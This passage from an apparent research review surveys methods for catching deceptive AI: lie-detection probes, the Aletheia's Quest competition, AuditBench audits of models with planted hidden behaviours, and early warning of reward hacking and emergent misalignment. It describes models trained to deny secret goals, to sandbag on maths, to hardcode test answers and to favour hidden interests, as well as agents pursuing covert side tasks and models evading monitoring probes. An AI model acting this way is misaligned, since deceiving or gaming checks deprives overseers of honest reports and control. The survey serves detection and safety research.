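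Llama-3.3-70B, the base for many of these models, is also unreliable when asked about itself. Without special training, it falsely reported having hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, in 17.5 to 20% of answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new model organisms on those two Qwen models. Some deliberately do badly on maths questions in English, and others have a fixed belief about the user's gender. Each mentions its secret in its written reasoning and denies it in its answer. The researchers kept only transcripts in which the reasoning showed the belief. Because training had taught the models this reasoning, the researchers also looked for the belief in new tasks. For example, they asked a Gender Secret model to translate "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective's form depends on the speaker's gender. The newer version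 used the trained gender in 78% of such tasks, and the older one in 60%.

They then tested three detectors that do not read the reasoning. The first was the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second, the did-you-lie probe, uses activations from the point where the model answers the question "Did you lie in the last message?". The third uses patterns in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives median results.

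| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe scores much lower on balanced accuracy than on AUROC because its threshold, again set on ordinary chat, is wrong for these models.

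Training was not the only cause of the decline. When Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret into a prompt instead, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions again had a balanced accuracy of about 0.5. Apparently, neither method can detect this kind of lie. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop.

An LLM judge that read both the reasoning and the answer scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to decide which transcripts contained lies. The judge did much worse on models that don't write out their reasoning. On prompted lies about trivia by Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 0.53, against 0.84 for the Goldowsky-Dill probe, though this comparison is unfair to the judge. A program that looked up the trivia answers would get nearly all of these cases right,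 so the low score probably reflects the untuned cut-off that Cooney and colleagues used, which counted an answer as a lie only if the judge was almost certain.

### Aletheia's Quest

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector in Aletheia's Quest, which Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric organised. Other groups had prepared the datasets, according to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026). The labels followed the belief-based definition of lying from Liars' Bench.

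In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model freely and use a small judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, it could also read the suspect's activations and the probabilities of its answers. EleutherAI, which took part, has published results for two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The table shows AUROCs averaged over three families of suspect models.

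| Detector | Track | Iris | Notus | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM judge (baseline) | Black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Unrelated questions (baseline) | Black-box | 0.587 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| Model's evaluation of itself (baseline) | Black-box | 0.503 | 0.524 | 0.513 |
| Best of three probes (baseline) | White-box | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI's entry | Black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
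| EleutherAI's entry | White-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The baseline judge had almost solved Iris before the competition began, so Iris was a poor test of whether activations help. On Notus, all the baselines performed close to chance.

EleutherAI led both tracks for most of the month. On the last day the team SAIN overtook it, scoring about 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track. These scores are probably somewhat inflated, because teams could submit a new version every 30 minutes and see its score on the same data. EleutherAI alone built around 290 versions of its detector. The organisers planned to decide the final ranking on a hidden test set, but do not appear to have published the results by early October 2026.

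### Activations or extra questions?

Both leading teams did about 0.02 better with white-box access. EleutherAI's white-box entry was its black-box entry with two additions, so we can examine where its gain came from.

In the black-box entry, the judge answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then rewrites the reply as a list of claims. Finally, it decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive. It makes this decision twice, with the order of the two options swapped.

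In the main addition, the detector shows the suspect model its own conversation, presented as someone else's to audit, and asks whether the final reply was accurate and honest. It then compares the probabilities of "no" and "yes" and gives the result the same weight as the judge's score. The competition counts this as white-box because the detector reads probabilities, but a black-box detector could ask the same question and use the written answer, or ask repeatedly to estimate the probabilities. A gain from this question would therefore come largely from asking it, not from white-box access (an elicitation confounder).

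The other addition is a linear probe, which EleutherAI used only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no claims it could check.

EleutherAI does not report how much each addition contributed, but the results for the three model families suggest that much of the gain came from the extra question. White-box access raised the average AUROC by about 0.04 for Qwen and 0.02 for Gemma, and did not raise it for Nemotron. EleutherAI had also found that asking a Qwen model to judge its own conversations as if they were another model's worked very well, but that this did not carry over to Gemma and Nemotron. The evidence is weak because the differences are small and EleutherAI trained a separate probe for each family. A clean test would give the judge the written answer first, then add the answer's probabilities, and only then add the probe.

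The strength of the judge also mattered. In the first week, a team reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 in the black-box track and beat every white-box entry submitted by then. The organisers later disqualified the team for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed.

Judges may do well partly because models know similar things. EleutherAI tested this with 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly every time and half wrongly every time. It paired each question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one", which is a lie only if Gemma knows the answer. Three judges still had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Simply checking whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question gave an AUROC of about 0.82. A text-based method can therefore sometimes infer what a model believes even when the reply contains no clue.

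The probes were much less consistent. After the competition, EleutherAI ran five of them on 28 datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one. Some of these reversals are too large to be chance, though with so many datasets an occasional one could be. In the competition, the did-you-lie probe had an AUROC of 0.338 for Gemma on Iris. Reversing the scores would raise this to 0.662, but someone using the probe on new, unlabeled data would not know to reverse them.

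### Telling FIBS

The most favourable result for probes so far comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026), which avoids much of the label problem by training only on statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation. For example, if a tool reports that a test failed and the model says it passed, a reader can label the statement without studying the model. The dataset has 163,016 conversations, and an estimated 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

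The researchers trained four kinds of probe, from ensembles of simple linear probes to a small transformer that reads activations from many tokens and six layers. They tested the probes on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden task alongside their official one. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No", which is a lie if the agent has just begun its hidden task, with its score for "Yes".

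The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, the two sets of test environments. The best text monitors reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was much larger at a false positive rate of 1%. On Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model in the study, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. The probes also cost far less to run.

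This is good evidence that probes can improve detection, but the baselines could have been stronger. The monitors did not see the agents' reasoning, because Hollinsworth and colleagues expect that future models may not reason in readable text. A company that can read the reasoning today would want to give it to the monitor. Monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI did worse than Kimi K3 because they blocked too many requests. The monitors were prompted language models, while the probes were trained on about 153,000 labelled examples. Comparing the probes with a text classifier fine-tuned on the same examples would show how much of their advantage comes from activations. The uncertainty intervals were computed by resampling the 700 runs in SHADE-Arena, which come from only 14 scenarios, so they may be too narrow for a claim about new scenarios.

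Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that a reader could not detect from the conversation alone. They used seven of the model organisms from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own, and asked each about its own hidden goal and about goals it did not have. Each model denied having any of these goals, but only the denial of its own goal was a lie. Their most complex probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, compared with the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues had found for their probes. But simply asking the model whether it had responded truthfully, and comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers, gave 0.913. However, the best probe beat this kind of question on the hidden tasks in the agent tests, at a 1% false positive rate.

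The probe did worst on the model that deliberately fails at maths, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right and the label wrong, because the model may not believe it has this goal when someone just asks about it. When they included an example of the behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. But Cooney and colleagues had found that their maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, which they took as evidence of a real belief. Both groups could be right if the model knows about its goal only while it is doing maths. Its denials at other times would then be mistakes rather than lies, and a detector would be wrong to flag them.

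## Finding hidden behaviour in an audit

Someone building a misuse detector or a lie detector knows what it should detect, but an auditor often doesn't know what to look for. Suppose the bank buys its chatbot from a supplier that secretly trained it to recommend the supplier's own insurance. The bank's auditor cannot train a probe for this behaviour before suspecting it, and there are countless other behaviours to suspect.

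Researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that they can check an investigator's answer. They then score an auditing tool by comparing how often the same investigator names the behaviour with and without the tool.

### How AuditBench works

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One copy gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Another passes the tests for impossible coding tasks by hardcoding the expected answers. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show in many ordinary replies, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

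The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. The transcript-trained models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The document-trained models learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a model called PRISM-4 displayed the behaviour. During the audit, a system prompt identified the model as PRISM-4.

Many of these models admitted their behaviour when asked, which would make an audit too easy. So the researchers collected confessions with an automated questioner and rewrote them to remove the admissions. In the milder training against confession, a model learned from the rewritten answers and from examples of the planted behaviour, which were included to preserve that behaviour. In the stricter training, it also learned to avoid the original confessions, and it then confessed less often. Two ways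 of planting and two ways of training against confession give four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations with the model under audit. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools, so each overall success rate covers 896 audits but only 14 behaviours.

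Allowing ten guesses is generous, because wrong guesses aren't penalised and an investigator could score some hits by listing common faults, such as flattery, without looking at the model. A real bank would have to check all ten guesses. Running the same investigator on the original Llama and comparing its guesses with the 14 behaviours would show how many hits it could get by chance or by listing common faults.

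### Which tools helped

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The researchers then added one tool at a time. Three black-box tools let the investigator get text from the model outside its usual role, by beginning the model's reply, having it write the user's side of a conversation, or having it continue plain text. Each of these three also came in a version with a helper, a language model that wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and returned all the results. Another black-box tool, Petri, supplied summaries of 50 conversations in which it had tested the model for troubling behaviour.

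| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 35.5 |
| Continuing plain text, with helper | Black-box | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's side, with helper | Black-box | 53.2 |
| Beginning the reply, with helper | Black-box | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without helper | Black-box | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Petri summaries | Black-box | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3 |

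The three tools made no difference without the helper. AuditBench does not include a baseline in which the helper writes 100 ordinary chat messages. That baseline would show how much of the gain with the helper comes from the unusual ways of getting text and how much from trying many more inputs.

The researchers tested five white-box tools: SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With the milder training against confession, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for document-trained models and left it at about 34% for transcript-trained models. With the stricter training, they lowered it by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for transcript-trained models.

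Across all 56 models, these gains and losses almost exactly cancel, but honesty steering did so badly that it pulls down the average. The other four white-box tools average about 3 points above ordinary chat. Most of that gain comes from the activation oracles and the second kind of steering, since SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any group of models.

The gain of 6.7 points on the first group comes from only 14 models, and a few results account for much of it. One of these models expresses scepticism whenever someone discusses a specific law to regulate AI. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles. Those two improvements account for about 1.8 of the 6.7 points. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools, so the tools may do better on it than they would on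 a new model. Two of the black-box tools with a helper did slightly better than activation oracles on this model, at 15 of 16.

The best black-box tool, continuing plain text with a helper, was just as uneven. It found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits in the two document-trained groups, but its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. This gap makes sense because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault is likely to produce something similar when it continues a text. On transcript-trained models with the stricter training, no tool of either type beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse.

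The comparison between black-box and white-box tools is also not quite even. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools each returned a fixed report on the model's activations for 50 general prompts, and the investigator could not apply them to its own prompts. If a model misbehaves only when it writes a certain kind of code, its activations on a general question may show no sign of this. The helper could take a hint from the investigator and write 100 inputs on the suspected topic.

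### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools' outputs without the investigator. In one test, they told a language model what the hidden behaviour was and asked whether each output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well in such tests but did not improve the audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text continuation as a tool, the investigator never tried it. On document-trained models where the investigator with a helper reliably found the behaviours, the investigator without the helper found them only about 15% of the time.

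Honesty steering is meant to make a model's answers more honest, but the steered models often produced false confessions, which distracted the investigator. Petri's summaries were also a distraction, and investigators who read them tested the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. They found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

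The investigator also failed to guess the right behaviour from good clues. For the model that hardcodes test answers, the SAE tool returned latents about input and output formats in competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoding. It made similar mistakes with black-box evidence. When Petri's summaries described one model growing increasingly enthusiastic over a conversation, the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

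If a tool brings no gain, a researcher can test which of these causes is responsible. If success rises when the tool's output appears in the investigator's prompt automatically, the investigator was not using the tool enough. If an equally long output from an unrelated model lowers success, the investigator is easily distracted. If success rises only when the investigator can choose from a list of possible behaviours, the output contains useful clues but the investigator cannot think of the right explanation. The investigator without the tool must get the same list, since it makes the task easier for both.

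### Human teams and secret-keeping models

Interpretability tools did somewhat better in earlier studies. In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues had four human teams audit a model without knowing its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs were one of several techniques in the audit, and that teams succeeded by inspecting which latents were active. So people can use SAEs to find a hidden objective, but with four teams and several techniques it is hard to say how much the SAEs added.

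Developers who audit their own models can also use a search of the training data as a baseline. If a model learned a fault from 40,000 documents describing that fault, a text search might find it before anyone looks at an activation. An outside auditor without access to the data would need a different baseline.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared black-box and white-box tools more directly. They trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One gives hints about a secret word, another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, and a third responds as if its user were a woman, or in another version a man. They then had a small language model guess the secret from a single exchange and the output of one tool. They told it what kind of secret to look for, so this task was easier than an AuditBench audit.

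When the exchange was ordinary, the logit lens and SAEs improved the guesses in most settings. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues extracted the same information from the original models, which had no secrets. This generally did not help, so the useful signal came from the training that added the secrets, not just from having more text to read.

When someone asked directly for the secret, white-box tools still helped with the encoded instruction and the user's gender. But black-box tools that began the model's reply or had it write the user's side of the conversation succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may not represent the secret at that moment. No tool worked well on the secret word, although the black-box tools did better when the researchers asked for it in another language.

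### How the training of the test models changes the result

The first draft of the same study reported better results for white-box tools on the secret-word models. Cywiński and colleagues later realised that training on a few hundred examples about one topic had biased the models' activations towards the secret, even when the secret was irrelevant. They added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data, and the white-box tools then performed much worse on those models.

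Szablewski and colleagues tested the extent of such artefacts. They built 61 small models with one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Any difference in how well a tool works on these models should therefore come mostly from how they learned the habit.

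With activation oracles, an investigator identified the habit in 41.1% of cases on average. The rate was only 10.8% for models that learned it during a repeat of one stage of their original training, which is closer to how a fault might arise by accident. It averaged 16.3% for new models trained on the outputs of the first ones. The training method that made a habit easiest to find varied with the habit, the tool and the base model. Repeating the training with the examples in a different order changed little, so chance is an unlikely explanation for these differences.

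Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably help, although it had with the secret-word models. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the habit clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four.

The white-box tools also usually had the original model for comparison, and they did worse without it. The bank could make that comparison only if the supplier provided a version of the chatbot from before the suspicious training.

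These results are a good reason to distrust a success rate measured on models all trained the same way. They don't show that black-box tools are more robust, because Szablewski and colleagues compared only white-box tools and left out one group of models whose habit was too easy to find by reading their outputs.

Training can also damage a model in ways that affect both types of tool. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared two of the cake-baking models that each showed the habit in 71% of cases. One answered ordinary questions normally and the other repeated itself. The logit lens revealed words about the habit more often in the model that answered normally.

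They also retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general ability recovered most. The models themselves may therefore partly explain its poor results on Pando, though the evidence is only correlational.

Wang and colleagues then trained 163 models, each with one of three medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Their investigator could question each model, read its reasoning, and use some of its limited turns for white-box tools. For the racial bias, all three tools improved the investigator's answers. For a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients, steering lowered the investigator's average score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. Because the study covers only three biases, it cannot show how often white-box tools help in general.

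Without white-box tools, the investigator did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (rank correlation of 0.79). This fits Denamganaï's argument that a white-box monitor can beat someone reading the transcript only on questions the transcript leaves open.

### Would a stronger investigator do better?

Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of 2026, and a stronger investigator might use the tools more often and ignore more of the noise. Capability matters for auditing. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), nine models looked for sabotage in records of research projects, and the more capable ones found more of it. But a stronger investigator also asks better questions in ordinary chat, so the gain from a white-box tool could grow or shrink.

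*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that automated auditors' results can depend on the context they receive, so the investigator should get the same briefing with and without the tool.

The best evidence on strong investigators comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which studied faults that nobody had planted. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that produces random numbers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misread it in only 1 of 30. The investigator, Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict whether such an edit would change a model's behaviour. It always saw the conversation, and in some versions of the test it could also query activation oracles, SAEs or a natural language autoencoder up to five times.

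None of the three tools improved the predictor's performance on either of the two models tested. The results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help. The tools therefore probably did not fail because too little effort went into them.

Opus used the tools' outputs, which improved some of its predictions and worsened others. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's outputs described a causal link between the feature and the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

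Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier for these tools to find because they produce concepts that don't fit the context. If a model is hiding the word "gold", its activations may represent gold in a conversation that never mentions it, and an investigator only has to notice the odd concept. The function's input names were in plain view, but the investigator had to work out that they mattered.

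This makes it less likely that AuditBench's white-box tools failed only because Haiku was too weak. But Opus was given a possible cause to judge, while an auditor has to think of one, and Haiku often went wrong at that step. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering, because changing the model's activations would come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. A more direct test would repeat the AuditBench audits with a stronger investigator, with and without each tool, on models trained in several ways.

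## Measuring early warning

An audit examines a model after it has learned a fault. An early warning would let developers act sooner, for example by stopping a training run before the model starts to cheat.

Suppose a company trains a coding model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. At step 900, the company's regular test first shows reward hacking, meaning that the model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of solving the tasks. An SAE latent associated with cheating crossed its alarm threshold at step 500, so its lead time is 400 steps. But the regular test uses only 50 answers. When the company tests the saved checkpoints with 1,000 answers each, the cheating already shows at step 600. The larger test has a lead time of 300 steps, so the latent's added lead time is only 100:

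added lead time = lead time of the method − lead time of the best cheap alternative.

The larger test detects the fault earlier because the fault is rare at first. If the model cheats in 1% of its answers at step 600, a test of 50 answers will contain no cheating about 60% of the time, while a test of 1,000 answers will contain about ten cases.

### Three kinds of early warning

| Setting | What the warning has to precede | Cheap alternatives |
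| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | The run that would cause the fault | An LLM that reads the training data, or a trial run with a small model |
| During training | The step at which behavioural tests show the fault | More test answers, or the probability of known bad answers |
| Within one response | The harmful text or action | An LLM judge that reads the unfinished text |

The value of an earlier warning differs across the three settings. A forecast made before training can save the whole cost of a run. During training, an earlier warning mainly saves compute, because a developer who notices a fault late can usually go back to an earlier checkpoint, unless the model can do damage while it trains. Within a response, an early alarm matters more for AI agents, whose actions can be hard to undo, than for text, which a company can often hold back until a judge has read all of it.

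Measuring the probability of known bad answers can reveal changes that sampling misses. If the probability of a particular harmful reply rises a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a hundred sampled answers will still almost certainly not include it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a measure of this kind on three fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning made a fixed misaligned answer more likely, relative to an aligned one, in nine of ten validation pairs for each model. All three models already gave misaligned answers to at least a quarter of test prompts, so we don't know whether the measure would have risen before misaligned answers appeared in ordinary tests.

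### Fixing the alarm threshold on harmless runs

Any signal can have a long lead time if its threshold is low enough, and the extreme case is an alarm that goes off at step 1 of every run. Before looking at the runs that go wrong, researchers should therefore use harmless runs to set each threshold so that the method and its alternatives have the same false alarm rate.

The false-alarm rate has to be measured per run. If a signal has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 100 checkpoints, and these chances are independent, 63% of harmless runs will have at least one false alarm. A simple solution is to record the signal's highest value in each harmless run and choose a threshold that few of these values exceed. This takes many runs, because even if 20 harmless runs produce no false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

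The harmless runs should also resemble the bad ones in everything except the fault. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple probes for reward hacking were very sensitive to response length, which grew during training, and that the model easily evaded them as a result. A threshold set on the starting model's short responses could be badly wrong a thousand steps later, even if the model never reward hacks.

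The date a behaviour starts depends on how its onset is defined. A signal will appear to give more lead time if onset means that half of all answers are hacks than if it means 5% are. The judge also matters, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates of misalignment change with the judge and the scoring threshold. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this well by dating the onset with 12 pairs of thresholds chosen in advance, taking the most common result, and reporting the earliest and latest results as an interval.

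Researchers then measure lead time on runs that go wrong, including runs where the alarm comes late or never. If a latent gives 400 steps of warning in half of the bad runs and none in the rest, an average of 400 would be misleading because it leaves out the runs with no warning. Researchers should choose the best simple baseline on separate validation runs, just as they would for a detector.

### Forecasts before training

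Reading the training data is a fairly strong baseline. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase a fault such as sycophancy or deception. However, language models that only read 100 training examples and guessed did badly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65.

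The researchers did better by splitting up the problem. An LLM searches the dataset for patterns that could corrupt a model, then scores how consistently the data push towards a given fault and how strongly they push towards any fault at all. A logistic regression combines these two scores with how often the fault appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs and how prone the model already is to it. This forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801 on models and datasets it had not seen, and random splits gave about the same result. The test had 426 questions, but with five models and 16 faults, each dataset can supply up to 80, so the questions may come from as few as six datasets. The faults were measured with multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently in conversation.

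Runjin Chen and others proposed a white-box way to make such forecasts in 2025, using persona vectors. A persona vector is the direction in activation space that separates a model's responses when prompted to show a trait, such as sycophancy, from its responses when prompted not to. To predict the effect of a dataset, researchers measure how much further its responses lie along this direction than the model's own responses to the same questions. The relevant test is whether this predicts better than an LLM that reads the same data. *Alignment Forecasting* does not settle this. It mentions a related white-box method but does not test it, because the method needs activations that proprietary models don't provide. Some of the paper's test models, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, have open weights, so a comparison on those should be possible.

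In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) use only a model's behaviour to forecast when reward hacking will take over. They recorded 325 training runs in which small Qwen models solved coding problems and could cheat through one of two loopholes. For each problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities that the model solves it, cheats or does something else. It learns from a few real runs how these probabilities change as training reinforces some answers, including how cheating on one problem spreads to others.

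After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted when a 4-billion-parameter model would start cheating in at least half its answers. Across eight new combinations of training settings, its median prediction was off by 11.3%. An estimate from five real runs with the same settings was off by 23.5%, because runs with identical settings can differ quite a lot. The model's initial rate of cheating was not enough to predict the onset.

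For the invented coding model, an error of 11.3% would be about 100 steps, as much as the latent's added lead time. But the simulator describes the range of runs to expect, so a latent could still add information by showing that a particular run is ahead of the forecast. Deng and colleagues did not test any internal signals.

### Progress measures for grokking

Research on grokking has contributed much to the idea that internal signals can precede behaviour. In grokking, a small network first memorizes its training examples and much later suddenly learns to solve new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30% of all possible sums and tested it on the rest.

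They found that the finished network represents each number as rotations around a circle at five frequencies, combines the rotations of the two inputs using trigonometric identities, and reads off the sum. They used this to build two measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when they keep only those five frequencies in its output. Excluded loss is its error on the training examples when they remove the five frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to rely on them.

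Excluded loss began to rise after about 1,400 passes through the training data, and the error on new sums began to fall after about 9,400. If the rise is treated as a warning, it came about 8,000 passes early. But the researchers could calculate excluded loss only because they had already analysed the finished network and knew which frequencies it would use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that progress measures typically have this limitation.

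A much simpler quantity, the sum of the network's squared weights, also moved early, falling steadily over the same 8,000 passes. Anyone can calculate it without knowing how the network adds. Excluded loss may therefore add almost no lead time, although the weights might also shrink in runs that never generalize, which would make their sum a poor warning sign. Nanda and colleagues used their measures to explain grokking, and acknowledge that they could not predict when it would happen. Later measures, such as those in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), also reveal hidden progress and don't require researchers to work out the network's algorithm first.

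### A latent that rose before the misalignment score

The best-known case for early warning in a large model comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow kind of bad data. For example, GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

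The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents and looked for latents that became more active after such fine-tuning. They steered the model with the top 1,000 and found one that controlled misalignment especially well. It activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad ones. When 5% of the examples were insecure code or subtly wrong health advice, the latent was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.

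However, each point in this comparison is a separate model trained on a different mixture, so the result doesn't show how many training steps of warning the latent would give. We also don't know whether the models with 5% bad data would have become misaligned with more training. If not, flagging them would be a false alarm by the standard of the misalignment test. The researchers had also chosen the latent using models they knew to be misaligned, including some trained on insecure code and bad health advice.

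Choosing a latent in advance for an unknown fault would be harder. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), most of the latents with the largest changes during fine-tuning had no apparent connection to alignment. OpenAI's result is somewhat more encouraging, since the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100 when the researchers ranked latents without using the misalignment test. Someone would still have had to recognize that those latents were important.

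The main comparison doesn't include a simpler early signal. Sampling more answers to the same prompts might not have helped. In another experiment, the researchers attribute a score of 0.1% to a single answer, which implies they tested roughly 1,000 answers. If they tested the mixtures the same way, a score of zero means the true rate was probably below 0.3%.

Other simple checks look more promising. A model trained on some wrong health advice may give wrong answers to health questions before it recommends robbing banks. Someone who read 100 random training examples would see about five bad ones, though subtle medical errors are easy to miss. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, even though that model scored 0% on the misalignment test. However, other behavioural tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

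Regular behavioural tests may also detect misalignment early enough. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models usually learn their task before they become misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90% of task performance.

### Warnings within one response

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, there is time to warn of an unsafe answer. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave harmful requests to open reasoning models and tried to predict whether the final answer would be safe. The reasoning can be misleading because a model may write that a request is illegal and then comply.

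The researchers trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of each sentence. They scored it with F1, a 0-to-100 measure that combines recall (the share of safe answers the probe identifies) and precision (the share of its "safe" predictions that are correct). Given the complete reasoning, limited to 500 tokens, the probe scored 69 on one benchmark. GPT-4.1 nano scored 52 using the text, and a fine-tuned text classifier scored 44.

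In a separate test, the probe's score rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues consider it reliable after about half of the reasoning. The probe does give an early signal, but they compared it with text monitors only on finished reasoning. It beat them there, which makes an early lead plausible, but the text classifiers did slightly better on shorter reasoning, so the gap could be smaller when the reasoning is unfinished.

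Another alternative is to interrupt the model and have it answer immediately. If its answer after ten sentences is harmful, its answer after fifty may well be too. Chan and colleagues generated such an answer after every sentence to label their data, but they do not report how well the early answers predict the final one. Predicting from early answers would be a good baseline for the probe, though it takes more compute.

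Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models on different shares of reward-hacking examples. They trained classifiers on SAE latents to distinguish the activations of a model trained only on reward-hacking examples from those of a model trained on ordinary examples. As the models reasoned, the average signal started high and then fell in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen. The same threshold may therefore give a warning later in one model than in another.

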